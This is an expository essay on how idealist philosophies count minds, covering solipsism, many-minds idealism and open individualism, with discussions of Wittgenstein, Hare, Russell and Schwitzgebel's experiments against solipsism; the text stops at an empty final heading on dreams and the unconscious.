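# How Many Minds Exist? Solipsism, Many Minds and Open Individualism as Idealist Answers

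## What does it mean to count minds, and why is the number open for an idealist?

Idealism is the view that reality consists fundamentally of minds, experiences or awareness. Materialists hold that everything is fundamentally physical, and dualists hold that mind and matter are equally basic. Idealist philosophies have developed in India, Tibet, Germany and Britain, and the usual example of an idealist is George Berkeley, an Irish philosopher who wrote in the early eighteenth century. Few academic philosophers now accept idealism. In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, David Chalmers (2019) reports that 4.3% of respondents to the PhilPapers Survey, a poll of the profession with results published in 2014, chose it as their account of the external world.

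Calling reality mental describes what kind of thing it is but leaves open how many minds there are. An idealist could hold that the only mind is their own, that there are billions, or that a single subject lives every life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idealism* (2015), Christian Wolff, a German philosopher of Berkeley's time, seems to have been the first to use "idealism" as a label in a classification of philosophies. He split idealists into "egoists", who take only themselves to be real, and "pluralists", who admit more than one mind. Later writers renamed egoism solipsism.

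### Kinds of idealism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two doctrines called idealism. An epistemological idealist thinks that our own minds shape everything we can know, but may grant that something exists independently of them. Immanuel Kant is the standard example. An ontological idealist thinks that reality is ultimately entirely mental. Only ontological idealism makes the number of minds a question about what reality as a whole contains, so it is the doctrine discussed here.

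Chalmers defines idealism broadly, as the thesis that mental facts ground, or make true, all concrete facts, a category that excludes mathematics. He distinguishes two versions, and the difference matters for counting minds. Anti-realist idealists hold that the world is only how things appear. On this view, for there to be an oak in a field is for one to appear there, coherently and in normal conditions. Realist idealists hold that the oak exists whether or not anyone observes it, and that its inner nature is mental. On their view, physics describes a structure of causes and relations, and mental states fill that structure. Chalmers thinks that the familiar refutations of idealism apply to the anti-realist version and that philosophers have hardly tested the realist one.

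An anti-realist has to explain what makes it true that an oak is there when nobody is looking at it, and the choice of explanation can change the number of minds. One explanation is that people would see the oak if they went to look. Another, Berkeley's, is that God perceives it, which adds a mind to the count.

Chalmers also sorts idealists by the size of the minds they treat as basic. Micro-idealists think the basic minds belong to the smallest physical things, such as quarks and photons, so there would be about as many basic minds as particles. Macro-idealists start from minds on the scale of humans and perhaps other animals, while cosmic idealists start from one mind that belongs to the universe or to a deity. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who built the world out of mind-like units called monads, is at least partly a micro-idealist. Hegel and F. H. Bradley lean towards cosmic idealism, as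 do the Advaita Vedanta and Yogacara schools of India. Berkeley combines the macro and cosmic kinds, since he treats both our minds and God's as basic.

Chalmers's scheme classifies the minds on which everything else depends, so it doesn't settle how many minds exist. A cosmic idealist can still believe in billions of finite minds that depend on the one cosmic mind, and a macro-idealist can be a solipsist who thinks that the only human-sized mind is their own. Chalmers also leaves room for idealists who think that experience needs no subject, in which case the number of subjects is zero however much experience there is.

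### Four things one might count

Suppose Anna and Ben look at the same oak from opposite sides of a field. The number of minds present depends on what "mind" refers to.

In the everyday sense there are two persons, each a human being with a name, a body and a history. Galen Strawson notes in *Metaphysics*, a part of his book on selves, that we sometimes use "subject of experience" to mean the whole human being and sometimes to mean an inner something that has the experiences.

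There are also two streams of experience. A stream is a connected series of experiences, such as one person's waking life, and it is unified at any moment because its parts occur jointly. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, borrow an example from Proust in which Marcel tastes the cake, feels the warm tea and remembers Combray, and there is something it is like to have all of these experiences at once. Anna's sight of the oak is joined in this way with the sound of wind in its leaves, but not with Ben's sight of the oak.

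Single experiences are harder to count. Anna's view of the tree might be one experience, or the green of the leaves might count separately from the brown of the bark. Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt that there is one right way to divide a stream of consciousness into experiences, though they mention that John Searle and Michael Tye treat each unified field of consciousness as exactly one experience. Some thinkers still make the single experience their basic unit. In *Analytic Nondualism*, Max Pohlmann (2024) starts from the present experience, which he takes to be the only thing whose existence is certain, and tentatively assumes that there are others like it. He therefore asks how many experiences exist instead of how many minds.

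The remaining option is to count subjects, and here the totals differ most. A subject is whatever has an experience, the "I" for which the experience is present. Most people are closed individualists, though they don't know the term. They take each person to be a separate subject who lasts through time, so they count two in the field. An empty individualist denies that any subject lasts, and counts a new one in each moment of Anna's looking and each moment of Ben's. An open individualist counts one, and says that the same subject is looking at the oak from both sides. If Anna is a solipsist, she also counts one, but because she thinks hers is the only experience there is and Ben is a figure within it.

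A definition can settle this dispute without argument. Schwitzgebel and Nelson use "conscious subject" for a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another and with nothing outside the bundle. Two disconnected bundles are then two subjects, which makes open individualism false by definition. Schwitzgebel and Nelson acknowledge that they chose this unusual sense for a particular purpose, and they do not offer it as a refutation of anyone. Here it is better to distinguish the subject that has experiences from the stream of experiences, which leaves open whether each stream has its own subject.

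A more radical doubt is that "how many subjects?" may have no answer. Daniel Kolak, who defends open individualism, argues that there is only one person. Garrett Thomson (2008), in *Counting subjects*, replies that Kolak's arguments instead establish that the subject is not a countable thing. He compares it to what Kant called the transcendental unity of apperception, roughly the fact that my experiences must all be able to belong to one consciousness. Thomson takes this to be a formal feature of experience, which cannot be counted the way human beings can. If he is right, removing the boundaries between subjects does not leave exactly one subject, and an open individualist needs a further reason to say that there is one.

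### Being alike and being one thing

Much of the argument depends on the word "same", which has two senses. Two ashtrays of one design on a coffee table are qualitatively identical, because they are exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because a thing is numerically identical only to itself. Arnold Zuboff uses this example in *One Self* (1990) to explain the ordinary view of experience. If two brains received precisely the same stimulation, most of us would say that two matching experiences took place, one at each brain, like the two ashtrays.

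Numerical identity can also hold without resemblance. On the ordinary view, Anna at five and Anna at fifty are numerically one person, although they differ in size, memory and opinions. So when an open individualist calls Anna and Ben the same subject, the claim is that one subject has two quite different views of the oak, not that Anna and Ben resemble each other.

Zuboff doubts that experiences should be counted the way we count objects like ashtrays. He points out that a novel is a type, a repeatable pattern, and its copies are tokens. Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are still one novel with one Huck. Open individualists differ from everyone else partly over whether a subject is more like the copy or the novel, and Zuboff's reasons for choosing the novel are part of his case for open individualism.

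### Why an idealist cannot just count brains

A materialist can count minds by counting working brains, but this method is rough. Zuboff quotes the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux on patients who had the main connection between the two halves of the brain cut to control epilepsy. When experimenters flashed the word "spoon" so that only the right hemisphere received it, the patient would report seeing nothing, then pick out a spoon by touch with the left hand. That looks like one person with two streams of consciousness, at least during the experiment. Schwitzgebel and Nelson add the Hogan twins, whose brains overlap and who can report each other's sensory experiences but differ in personality, and argue that, on most naturalistic theories, the number of conscious subjects need not always be a definite whole number. For the materialist, facts about brains still determine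 the answer, even if the answer is that there is no exact number.

Idealists also accept that brains exist. Uwe Meixner (2016), in *Idealism and Panpsychism*, treats the brain as an object of experience, though usually not of its owner's experience, and other people experience it only indirectly. Meixner accepts everything that neuroscience finds about the dependence of consciousness on the brain, and regards that dependence as a contingent fact about the course of experience. But because he holds that experiences are more basic than brains, he cannot use brains to determine the number of subjects at the fundamental level.

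If brains are appearances, then a scan of Ben's head gives Anna more appearances, and a solipsist can accept all of them without accepting that there is a second stream of experience. The realist idealist is in a somewhat better position, because Ben's brain may be the outward look of a mental process that goes on whether or not Anna is watching. But the scan can't show whether that process is a subject in its own right or part of a larger subject's experience. An idealist can use brains as evidence of minds only after adopting a principle that links the two, and the disagreement about how many minds exist begins with the choice of that principle.

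On Meixner's own proposal, the number of subjects depends on which kind is being counted. He finds the idea of just one subject absurd, because he and his reader would then be identical. Yet he thinks that an objective world requires all experiences to come together in a single experience, and that this total experience must have a subject. He therefore gives each ordinary experience two subjects: a "manifest" one, such as Anna or Ben, and a "transcendental" one that is the same in every case.

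### Three facts that any answer must explain

Anna can shut her eyes or walk away, but she cannot turn the oak into a birch by wishing. Our experiences are orderly, and we cannot change them however we like. In Chalmers's example, a table looks one way from here and a related way from over there, and will look much the same tomorrow. We ordinarily explain this pattern by a single table that causes all these views. An idealist who thinks the table is made up of the views needs a different explanation. Something can be mental and still be outside anyone's control, as a bad headache is, so idealism does not have the absurd implication that we could have whatever world we liked. Meixner lists the idea that it does among the prejudices against idealism.

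People's reports also agree. Anna says that the oak has lost a large branch, and Ben, who has not heard her, says so too. The more separate the minds are, the harder this intersubjective agreement is to explain. Meixner describes each subject's stream as apparently "a closed world in itself", and asks how experiences in different streams could jointly settle what is real when nobody has direct access to more than one. For a solipsist, Ben's report is only something that Anna hears, but its match with what she sees still needs explaining.

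Then Ben stubs his toe on a root. Anna sees him wince but feels nothing in her own foot. Luke Roelofs, in *Combining Minds*, says that any theory of combined minds has to deal with the appearance that subjects are exclusive, meaning that no experience of one can belong to another. Those who believe in many minds can take this appearance at face value, and the solipsist has no pain of Ben's to explain. The appearance is a problem for the open individualist, who holds that the subject who sees through Anna's eyes also feels the pain in Ben's toe.

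### The three answers

The table sets out the main positions, with Anna as the person who holds each of them.

| Answer | Subjects | Streams of experience | What Ben is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solipsism | One | One | A figure in Anna's experience |
| Many-minds idealism | Two or more | Two or more | Another subject |
| Open individualism | One | Many | The same subject as Anna, in another life |

Many-minds idealism is unrelated to the "many-minds" interpretation of quantum mechanics. Its adherents disagree about whether God counts as one of the minds and whether the subjects last. Solipsists usually appeal to parsimony, asking why they should believe in more minds than the one they are sure of.

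Solipsists and open individualists both hold that there is only one subject, so their views are easy to confuse. They disagree about how many lives that subject lives. A solipsist believes there is only one life, and that nobody suffers when Ben hurts his toe. According to open individualists, Ben's life is as conscious as Anna's, and somebody does feel the pain in his toe.

Unlike the other two, open individualism is not in itself a form of idealism. Zuboff calls his version universalism, and Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* classes it as a theory of personal identity more than a theory of consciousness. In an interview summarized in Summify's *How Personal Identity Persists Through Time*, he treats the view as neutral between materialism, dualism, panpsychism (the view that mind is present throughout nature) and idealism. This fits his 1990 claim that the one self is no "strange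 new substance", just as calling various books instances of writing doesn't create another book. He thinks an experience is mine because of its immediacy, its first-person presence to whoever has it, and that this immediacy is the same in all experience, whatever the world is made of.

A materialist could therefore be a universalist, and an idealist could reject universalism. Even a cosmic idealist could reject it by holding that a single cosmic mind contains or produces finite subjects who are numerically distinct from it and from each other.

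## Does idealism lead to solipsism?

Critics of idealism often argue that anyone who denies that matter exists will also have to deny that other people exist. Henkel (2012), in *How to Avoid Solipsism While Remaining an Idealist*, explains that if solipsism is untenable and idealism leads to it, then idealism is untenable too. Most idealists have replied that idealism does not lead to solipsism, but a few have accepted solipsism, among them Ratnakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of medieval India.

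### What a solipsist might be claiming

The preface to Dadaczyński, Olszewski and Wolak's essay collection *De Solipsismo* (2020) describes solipsism as a view that people consider obviously false yet irrefutable, and that is more complicated than it looks because it has so many versions. Three versions matter here.

Solipsism about what exists is the claim that mine is the only mind. Its narrow form allows only my conscious experience, not any unconscious part of my mind. Caspar Hare, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told MIT News that a solipsist can insist either that other people have no inner lives or that there are no other people. A materialist could make the first claim and regard other people as living bodies without experiences. An idealist denies that there is any mindless matter for those bodies to be made of, so for an idealist solipsist the two claims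 are nearly the same.

Solipsism about what can be known is the claim that I cannot know whether any other mind exists. Anna could accept this and still think Ben is probably conscious. *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism* nevertheless argues that, for creatures like us, this view is already a form of scepticism about the external world, because without knowledge of other minds we would lose a vast range of empirical knowledge. For instance, if Anna does not know that Ben has a mind, she can hardly treat what he tells her as testimony.

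According to the solipsism of the present moment, only the present experience exists, so Anna's childhood is no more real than Ben's. Pohlmann calls this the most radical solipsism imaginable. Anna's memories are not evidence against it, because remembering is something she does now. Pohlmann quotes Bertrand Russell's observation that what we call knowledge of the past could be just what it is "even if no past had existed".

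An argument for one of these views does not necessarily support the others. For example, if Anna cannot find out whether Ben has a mind, it does not follow that he lacks one.

### The argument from parsimony

Henkel gives two reasons for thinking that idealism ends in solipsism. One starts from intersubjective agreement. If Anna perceives only her own ideas, the simplest way for her to explain why Ben agrees with her about the oak may be to say that Ben is one of those ideas. The other starts from parsimony, the principle that we should not believe in more than we need. Idealists often use this principle against matter, and a critic can turn it against them:

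1. I should not believe in anything that I do not need in order to explain my experience.
2. I can explain my experience without matter.
3. So I should not believe in matter.
4. I never experience anyone else's mind, and I can explain my experience without other minds too.
5. So I should not believe in other minds.

Henkel thinks that belief in other minds is even harder to justify than belief in matter. Anna at least seems to perceive Ben's body. If an idealist can make her doubt that his body exists independently of her, she has still less reason to believe in his mind, which she has never perceived.

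Even if every step is correct, step 5 only leaves Anna agnostic about Ben, which is different from believing that he does not exist. To become a solipsist about what exists, she needs a stronger rule that tells her to deny the existence of whatever she can do without. Some philosophers treat the theory with fewer posits as more likely to be true, but Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, doubts that this is justified. He reviews four accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in science and finds that none of them extends naturally to two prominent uses of it in philosophy. This suggests to him that parsimony has no evidential value in typical philosophical disputes. If he is right, solipsists cannot use parsimony to argue against other minds, and idealists cannot use it to argue against matter.

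The rule is also unclear about what we should have fewer of. Nolan (1997) distinguishes qualitative parsimony, which means fewer kinds of thing, from quantitative parsimony, which means fewer individual things. The philosopher David Lewis valued qualitative parsimony but saw no presumption in favour of quantitative parsimony. According to *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, many metaphysicians share his attitude, partly because they regard the number of individuals of a given kind as a purely empirical matter.

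If a theory's simplicity depends only on how many kinds of thing it includes, an idealist can stop at step 3 without inconsistency. Leaving out matter makes a theory simpler because it removes a kind. But Anna is already sure that one mind exists, so adding Ben's, or billions more, adds no new kind. Pohlmann argues similarly that since you know one experience, you are much more justified in assuming that there are others like it than in assuming an objective world unlike anything you know.

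A solipsist can answer that we may divide kinds as finely as we like. Metaphysical Values (2012), a philosophy blog, points out that if everything belongs to the single kind "entity", the rule never helps us choose between two theories that each posit something. But if every predicate marks a kind, each new individual brings a new kind with it, and we are back to counting individuals. The solipsist can still say that "experience that is not mine" is a kind of which Anna has no example, but then has to explain why being mine should make a difference in kind. Without that explanation, Anna's headache and Ben's look like two examples of the same kind.

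The solipsist can also insist that the number of individuals a theory posits matters. When physicists found energy missing from beta decay, a type of radioactive decay, they posited one unseen particle for each decay, though many lighter particles could have carried off the same energy. Their choice was sensible and looks like an instance of quantitative parsimony. But the one-particle and many-particle theories accounted for the same measurements, so the comparison helps the solipsist only if Anna's mind alone explains as much as Anna's and Ben's together, which is what step 4 asserts.

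One of the two claims in step 4, that we never experience other minds, gives the argument little support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* grants that we never know directly that someone else is in a given mental state, but points out that this doesn't mean we lack knowledge of it. In any case, step 1 concerns what we need for explanation, so if Anna is a solipsist, she still has to explain why Ben's report of the fallen branch matches what she sees. She could call the match a brute regularity in her experience, or she could attribute it to an unconscious part of her own mind, which would take her beyond the narrow form of solipsism. Whether other minds would explain the match better depends on the evidence, and some people have even proposed testing solipsism by experiment.

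Many idealists do not rely on steps 1 to 3. Berkeley appealed to parsimony, but he also argued that the notion of matter makes no sense. Anna cannot say the same about the notion of a mind, since she has one. The realist idealists in Chalmers's classification, who accept unobserved oaks, do not limit the world to what they need to explain their own experience. The parsimony argument seriously threatens only people whose sole argument against matter is that they do not need it.

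Such a person will also find it hard to stop at solipsism about other people. Anna is not now experiencing yesterday's headache, and she could explain her present experience without it, by supposing only that she has a memory of one. By the rule she used to reject Ben's mind, she should also reject her own past experiences. If she trusts her memory instead, she accepts evidence for an experience she is not having, and she needs a reason to reject the evidence of Ben's wince. One possible reason is that she remembers the headache from the inside but sees the wince only from the outside. If she instead accepts only her present experience, she faces Pohlmann's question of why, out of all the experiences that could exist, only this one does.

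### Can anyone state solipsism?

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a different difficulty in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). He held that a sentence says something only if it describes a way things could be but might not be. In remark 5.6 he writes, "The limits of my language mean the limits of my world." To say that the world contains only this much, I would have to see past its limits and compare what is inside with what is missing. He therefore writes at 5.62 that what the solipsist means is quite correct, but cannot be said and only shows itself.

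He then looks for the "I" to whom this world belongs. If he wrote a book called *The World as I Found It*, he would report on his body and which parts obey his will, but he could not mention the subject (5.631). He holds that the subject is a limit of the world, not a part of it, and compares it to an eye, which does not appear in its own visual field. Nothing I see allows me to infer that an eye is seeing it (5.633).

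Wittgenstein says in remark 5.64 of the Tractatus that solipsism, followed through strictly, coincides with pure realism. Suppose Anna, standing in a field with Ben and an oak, insists that everything is her world. By "her" she cannot mean the woman called Anna, who is one of the things in that world, along with Ben and the oak. She must mean the subject to whom all of these appear, and Wittgenstein says that this self shrinks to a point without extension, leaving only the reality that goes with it. The field, the oak and the two people remain, and a realist would list the same things. He adds at 5.641 that the philosophical self is not the human being, the human body or the soul that psychologists study.

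Wittgenstein's remarks give little help to a solipsist who wants to say that exactly one mind exists, because she cannot find the subject they leave her with among the things she counts. Thomson drew a similar lesson against Kolak's claim that there is only one person. But the remarks don't straightforwardly refute solipsism either. Scholars disagree about how much sympathy Wittgenstein had for the solipsist, and near the end of the book he calls his own propositions nonsensical. The coincidence with realism also leaves the main dispute open, because Anna and the realist may both list Ben and his wince but must still decide whether to list the pain in his toe.

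Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains what later philosophers named the private language argument. Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns. Nobody else can know what the sensation is, and it has no outward sign. "S" can have a meaning only if using it correctly differs from merely seeming to, and in this case there is no difference, because whatever seems right to the man will be right. Checking one memory against another does not give him a standard. Wittgenstein compares it to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it printed is true.

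A solipsist seems to be in the position of Wittgenstein's diarist with every word she uses, since she thinks she has only her own experiences to talk about. Henkel says that if Wittgenstein's argument is correct, solipsism is incoherent. If I were alone in the universe, I would have no language and could not even ask whether I was alone. Since I evidently can ask, it seems to follow that I am not alone.

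The usual reply is that the argument concerns meaning and not what exists. It does not rule out a universe that contains a single toothache and nobody with a word for it. Nor does it clearly rule out a solitary speaker. Wittgenstein argued against a language that no one else *could* understand. Other people could understand Anna's word "oak" if they existed, and the solipsist need only claim that they happen not to exist. In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud objected more generally that arguments of this type show at most that we must believe something, or that it must seem to be so, if we are to have language at all. Suppose Anna calls a birch an oak and hears Ben correct her. If the correction keeps her use of the word correct, it seems to do so whether or not there is a mind behind the voice. A defender of Wittgenstein will say that an apparent correction is just another entry in the diary.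 The disagreement is then about whether orderly experience alone can provide a standard of correctness.

McCarty formulates a version of solipsism that, he argues, the private language argument does not refute. He also argues that no deductive argument can refute it from premises a committed solipsist would accept, because whatever follows logically from the solipsist's truths is also true for the solipsist. A successful refutation would need another form of inference. The British idealist J. M. E. McTaggart thought he could prove solipsism false, but if McCarty is right, a proof against this version must include a premise the solipsist would reject.

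### Schopenhauer's fortress

Arthur Schopenhauer, himself an idealist, conceded in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818) that solipsism cannot be disproved. The book opens with the statement "The world is my representation." He observed that I know my own body both from the outside, as one object among others, and from the inside, as will, but that I know everything else only from the outside. He called someone who concludes that everything else is a mere phantom a theoretical egoist. A practical egoist acts as if only their own person were real.

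Schopenhauer grants that nobody can refute theoretical egoism by proof, but says philosophers have used it only as a sceptical sophism. He thinks a person who seriously believed it would belong in a madhouse and need a cure more than a refutation. He compares it to a small frontier fortress that no army can take but whose garrison can never come out, so an army can safely leave it behind.

Schopenhauer's comparison gives no evidence that solipsism is false. It expresses his judgement that an irrefutable view should not delay further inquiry. He wanted to get on with his own argument that other things have an inner side like the one he finds in himself. Materialists have no proof against solipsism either, so the lack of one is not a special problem for idealists.

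### Hare's egocentric presentism

Someone who is sure that other minds exist may still feel that solipsism is partly right. Anna may find that her own toothache is present in a way that Ben's never is. Hare develops this thought into a theory called egocentric presentism in *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects* (2009). An idealist could adopt the theory, although Hare does not argue for idealism and allows that physical objects such as stars and hands can also be present in this way.

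Everyone agrees that Anna's toothache is present to Anna and that Ben's is present to Ben. As Markosian explains in his review *Are You Special?*, Hare adds that some experiences and their objects are simply present, not just present to someone, and that only one subject's experiences have this property. Hare models this view on the A-theory of time, according to which the present moment is special in itself, not just in relation to whoever is speaking.

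Part of Hare's motivation is ethical. Most of us would rather a stranger were scalded by boiling water than be scalded ourselves, but we also want less suffering overall, and these preferences can conflict. They no longer conflict if my pains are the present ones and present pains are worse. Markosian answers that wanting to reconcile one's preferences is no reason to believe a metaphysical theory. McDaniel (2012), reviewing the book in *Caspar Hare, On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects*, rejects as absurd the idea that a pain is worse simply because it is mine.

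Hare's other main argument concerns an imaginary operation. Surgeons replace Adam's brain with a crude silicon device while a machine creates a duplicate of him next door. If Hare were Adam, he would think he might next have the experiences of either the man with the silicon brain or the duplicate. Yet when he considers the case from the outside, he thinks Adam could not be the man with the silicon brain. He reconciles these judgements by saying that presence could jump to someone who is not Adam. Markosian thinks ordinary uncertainty about personal identity explains the judgements just as well.

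Hare drops the solipsist's claim that there are no other minds. He told MIT News that he is not denying that other people "are fully conscious, and have brains and minds like my own". By his definition, Ben is conscious because, from Ben's point of view, Ben's experiences are present. The phrase "from Ben's point of view" works somewhat like "in the story", in that a sentence can be true with it and false without it. When Ben says that the pain in his toe is present, Anna should regard his statement as "false, but rightly so". Hare keeps the solipsist's conviction that one subject is special in reality and not only from their own point of view. His theory also supplies the difference in kind that the solipsist needed in the argument from parsimony. But since Hare accepts that experiences without presence exist, his theory gives Anna no reason to deny that Ben has experiences.

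Ben can say all of this about himself. Hare encourages him to, because Hare thinks it makes sense for each of us to regard ourselves as the special one. Johnston's *Introduction* (2009) to the book mocks this by remarking how lucky readers are that the special one is the author. Anna and Ben cannot both be the only person with present experiences, and neither can offer any evidence that the other couldn't offer too.

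McDaniel suggests that presence might be one specific form of a more general property, as scarlet is one specific colour, and that each person's experiences might have a different form of it. This would explain why Anna's experiences are present from her point of view and Ben's from his, without privileging anyone. McDaniel finds no independent argument against this view in Hare's book.

A defender of Hare can reply that the same complaint applies to time. People in 1900 also said "now", and A-theorists do not conclude that 1900 is as present as today. Conitzer (2020), in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, argues that anyone who believes in a special "now" should also believe in a special "I". On that view, his trip through airport security yesterday is not present, and neither is the breakfast that David is eating in Australia right now. This will not persuade someone who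 rejects both, and Conitzer leaves open whether it is better to accept both or reject both.

Markosian also asks why presence should attach to just one person, and why to this one. Many philosophers who believe that only the present exists can easily answer the same question about time. They say that other times are only abstract descriptions, and that the present is the one that the concrete world makes true. Hare cannot say this about Ben, who is as concrete as Anna. Hare uses a system of worlds, one for each subject, to work out which statements about points of view are true, but says that only one of these worlds exists. Pohlmann argues that if the others are merely ways of talking, Hare is left with a strong solipsism after all. Christian List avoids this result by accepting many first-personal worlds, one for each subject, all sharing the same objective facts. On List's theory, Anna's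 experiences are present in her world and Ben's are present in his, and neither of them is special.

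## Can experience count against solipsism?

If McCarty is right, nobody can deduce that solipsism is false from premises a committed solipsist accepts. But we can still make a weaker kind of argument by comparing how well solipsism and its rivals explain what the solipsist experiences. Scientists often choose between hypotheses this way, without proving that the one they reject is impossible.

### Russell's cat

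Russell (1912), in *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, concedes that it is not logically absurd to suppose that the world consists of himself and his experiences. He also sees that he cannot appeal to other people's testimony, because it reaches him only as his own sights and sounds. He therefore looks within his private experience for something that points beyond it.

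Russell's example is a cat that he sees in one part of the room and later in another. If the cat is only a set of his sensations, it never crossed the space between, but stopped existing and then began again somewhere else. It is also hungrier than before, and Russell finds it odd that appetite "should grow during nonexistence as fast as during existence". A set of sensations could not be hungry at all, since patches of colour cannot feel hunger. He thinks human speech is even harder to explain without supposing that there is a thought behind it. He concludes that the simpler hypothesis is that objects exist independently of him. He admits that this argument is weaker than one could wish, and adds in its support that belief in an external world is instinctive and that we have no good reason to give it up.

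Russell was defending physical objects, but an idealist can use much of his argument. A hungry cat is having an experience, and if the experience isn't Russell's, it belongs to some other mind. Something must also keep the cat in existence while nobody is looking at it, but the argument doesn't show that this something is non-mental.

Schwitzgebel and Moore (2015), in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, like Russell's general approach but find two weaknesses in his version. One is its appeal to simplicity. The ordinary picture of the world includes billions of people and far more objects, which behave in complicated and unpredictable ways, so it is odd to call it simpler than a single stream of experience. Counting kinds instead of individuals would not help Russell, because the solipsist can point out that mind-independent objects are an additional kind.

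The other weakness is that a solipsist can offer some explanation of the examples Russell calls "utterly inexplicable" for her. People dream of hungry cats and talkative strangers. Russell replies that science can more or less account for dreams if we assume a physical world. But a solipsist can make her own assumption and account for the cat as an imperfect projection of herself. Her explanation is sketchy, but Schwitzgebel and Moore think the scientific explanation of dreaming is sketchy too.

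Russell needed a case in which the two hypotheses lead to different expectations. The philosopher Karl Popper came closer when he argued against solipsism by pointing to his inability to write Shakespeare's plays. In *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), Schwitzgebel sees a resemblance between this argument and his own experiments, but thinks that Popper, like Russell, did not properly consider how a solipsist might reply.

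### Rules for a solipsist's experiment

Eric Schwitzgebel ran three experiments on himself in a single day in 2012, with his graduate student Alan Moore as assistant and opponent. He was arguing against narrow solipsism, not every form of scepticism, and he allowed himself to assume that he knew what he was experiencing, that he could remember what had happened since the experiments began, and that he could use ordinary scientific reasoning. He also kept his concepts, wherever they had come from. He did not assume that anything, including himself, had existed the day before.

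An easier test would be to will something and see whether it happens. Schwitzgebel willed himself to draw the queen of clubs from a deck and got a ten of diamonds (a seven of spades in the 2024 book). Some remarks by Locke, Berkeley and Fichte suggest that a solipsist should have full control over her experience, in which case one wrong card would refute solipsism. But Schwitzgebel sees no reason for a solipsist to accept this, since he cannot control the shifting colours he sees with his eyes closed either.

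Schwitzgebel argued that if his conscious experience is all there is, he should find nothing that can reason better than he can or keep hold of details he has forgotten. He therefore looked for evidence of such a thing. A solipsist could refuse to make any predictions, or could copy those of people who believe in an external world. Schwitzgebel considers both moves unscientific, because the first makes solipsism untestable and the second makes it a more complicated version of its rival that never predicts anything new.

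### Primes, lists and chess

In the first experiment, a spreadsheet generated 20 four-digit numbers, leaving out multiples of 2, 3 and 5. Schwitzgebel spent about two seconds guessing whether each number was prime. The spreadsheet then labelled them all, and he worked out the answers by hand. He reasoned that if solipsism were true, the labels would be no more accurate than his guesses, since nothing else would exist that could do the calculation. His hand calculations agreed with the spreadsheet in 19 cases and with his guesses in only 11. When he repeated the test with Roman numerals, the scores were 19 and 13. He later found that both of the spreadsheet's apparent mistakes were his own, one in long division and one in converting a Roman numeral. Even with the original scores, a statistical program calculated that if the spreadsheet were no more accurate than he was, the chance of so large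 a difference would be 0.8% for the first version and 4.4% for the second.

The second experiment tested Schwitzgebel's memory. Moore read out 20 three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel recalled 7, then recognized 14 when they were mixed with 20 new ones. With 20 groups of three letters and a two-minute delay, he recalled 8 and recognized 18. Moore then showed him lists and said they were the originals. Schwitzgebel reasoned that if solipsism were true, only his own memory could connect these lists to the earlier ones, so the items he had forgotten should reappear only by chance.

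To let Schwitzgebel check whether the forgotten items had come back, Moore revealed the simple rule he had used to produce each list. The numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012. The letters came from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech with every other letter left out, so that the title phrase became IAE and DEM. Schwitzgebel confirmed by hand that all 20 items on each new list fitted its rule. The items he had recalled fitted too, which suggested that the same rules had produced the original lists and that the forgotten items had therefore returned. Schwitzgebel and Moore estimate that even with a billion simple rules to choose from, the odds of one of them matching at least seven of the 20 items by luck are about one in a million.

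In the third experiment Schwitzgebel, who believed he was bad at chess, played 20 games against Moore, who had said he was good at it. Each player had about five seconds per move. Schwitzgebel expected that if no intelligence in the universe were greater than his own, he would lose no more often than chance would allow. He lost 17 games, won two and drew one by stalemate. Moore's moves surprised him, but he could see how good they were once Moore had made them.

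### Can laws of experience explain the results?

Luck does not plausibly explain the spreadsheet's success. If each label had an even chance of being right, the probability of getting at least 19 out of 20 right would be about one in 50,000. The solipsist needs something to connect the labels to the numbers, and the obvious candidate is a brute law that links one experience directly to another.

Schwitzgebel and Moore accept that there could be laws relating experiences to one another. For example, when I seem to move my eyes to the left, my visual field shifts to the right, and when I see a sphere and reach for it, I feel something round. John Stuart Mill thought such laws could account for regularities like these, and Schwitzgebel agrees that the regularities don't force a solipsist to believe in a real sphere.

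A law for the primes is harder to find. 1867 and 3023 are prime and 1387 is not, yet on the page 1867 looks no more like 3023 than like 1387. MMCCCXXXIII is also prime and looks like none of them. The correctly labelled primes share a mathematical property that Schwitzgebel was not aware of when the labels appeared. A basic law that made the word "prime" appear whenever some marks stood for a prime number, in any notation he could read, would be strangely specific. No special law about primes is needed if something carried out a calculation.

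A solipsist can reply that we have no idea what laws to expect in a world made only of experiences. Schwitzgebel takes this seriously and wonders more than once whether he is being unfair to solipsism. But a solipsist who has no idea what to expect must spread her expectations over a great many patterns, and in most of them the labels are wrong. Someone who believed the computer existed expected the labels to be right before they appeared. The solipsist can add the necessary law afterwards, but then the results don't support her view.

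This objection also affects some idealists who are not solipsists. An anti-realist who explains the unseen oak by what people would see if they looked also relies on a law connecting experiences that have nothing behind them. That law needs the same defence, however many minds the anti-realist accepts.

The solipsist could also explain the memory test by letting causes work backwards in time. Schwitzgebel might have invented the rules when Moore seemed to announce them, and the invention might then have caused the sounds he had heard earlier. This would neatly explain the match, but Schwitzgebel and Moore call it desperate by ordinary scientific standards. Without backward causation, the sounds would have to cause the later sight of the same items, though nothing preserved them in between. Believers in an external world also accept odd mental connections, as when an advertisement brings back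 a loosely related memory, but they assume that events in the brain connect the two. The narrow solipsist has nothing that could do so.

More recently, Gao (2023), in *Quantum mechanics refutes solipsism*, offers an argument based on quantum experiments and describes it as more conclusive than earlier ones. But a solipsist would still know the outcomes of those experiments only as her own experiences, so she could try to propose brute laws for them as well.

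### Dreams and the unconscious

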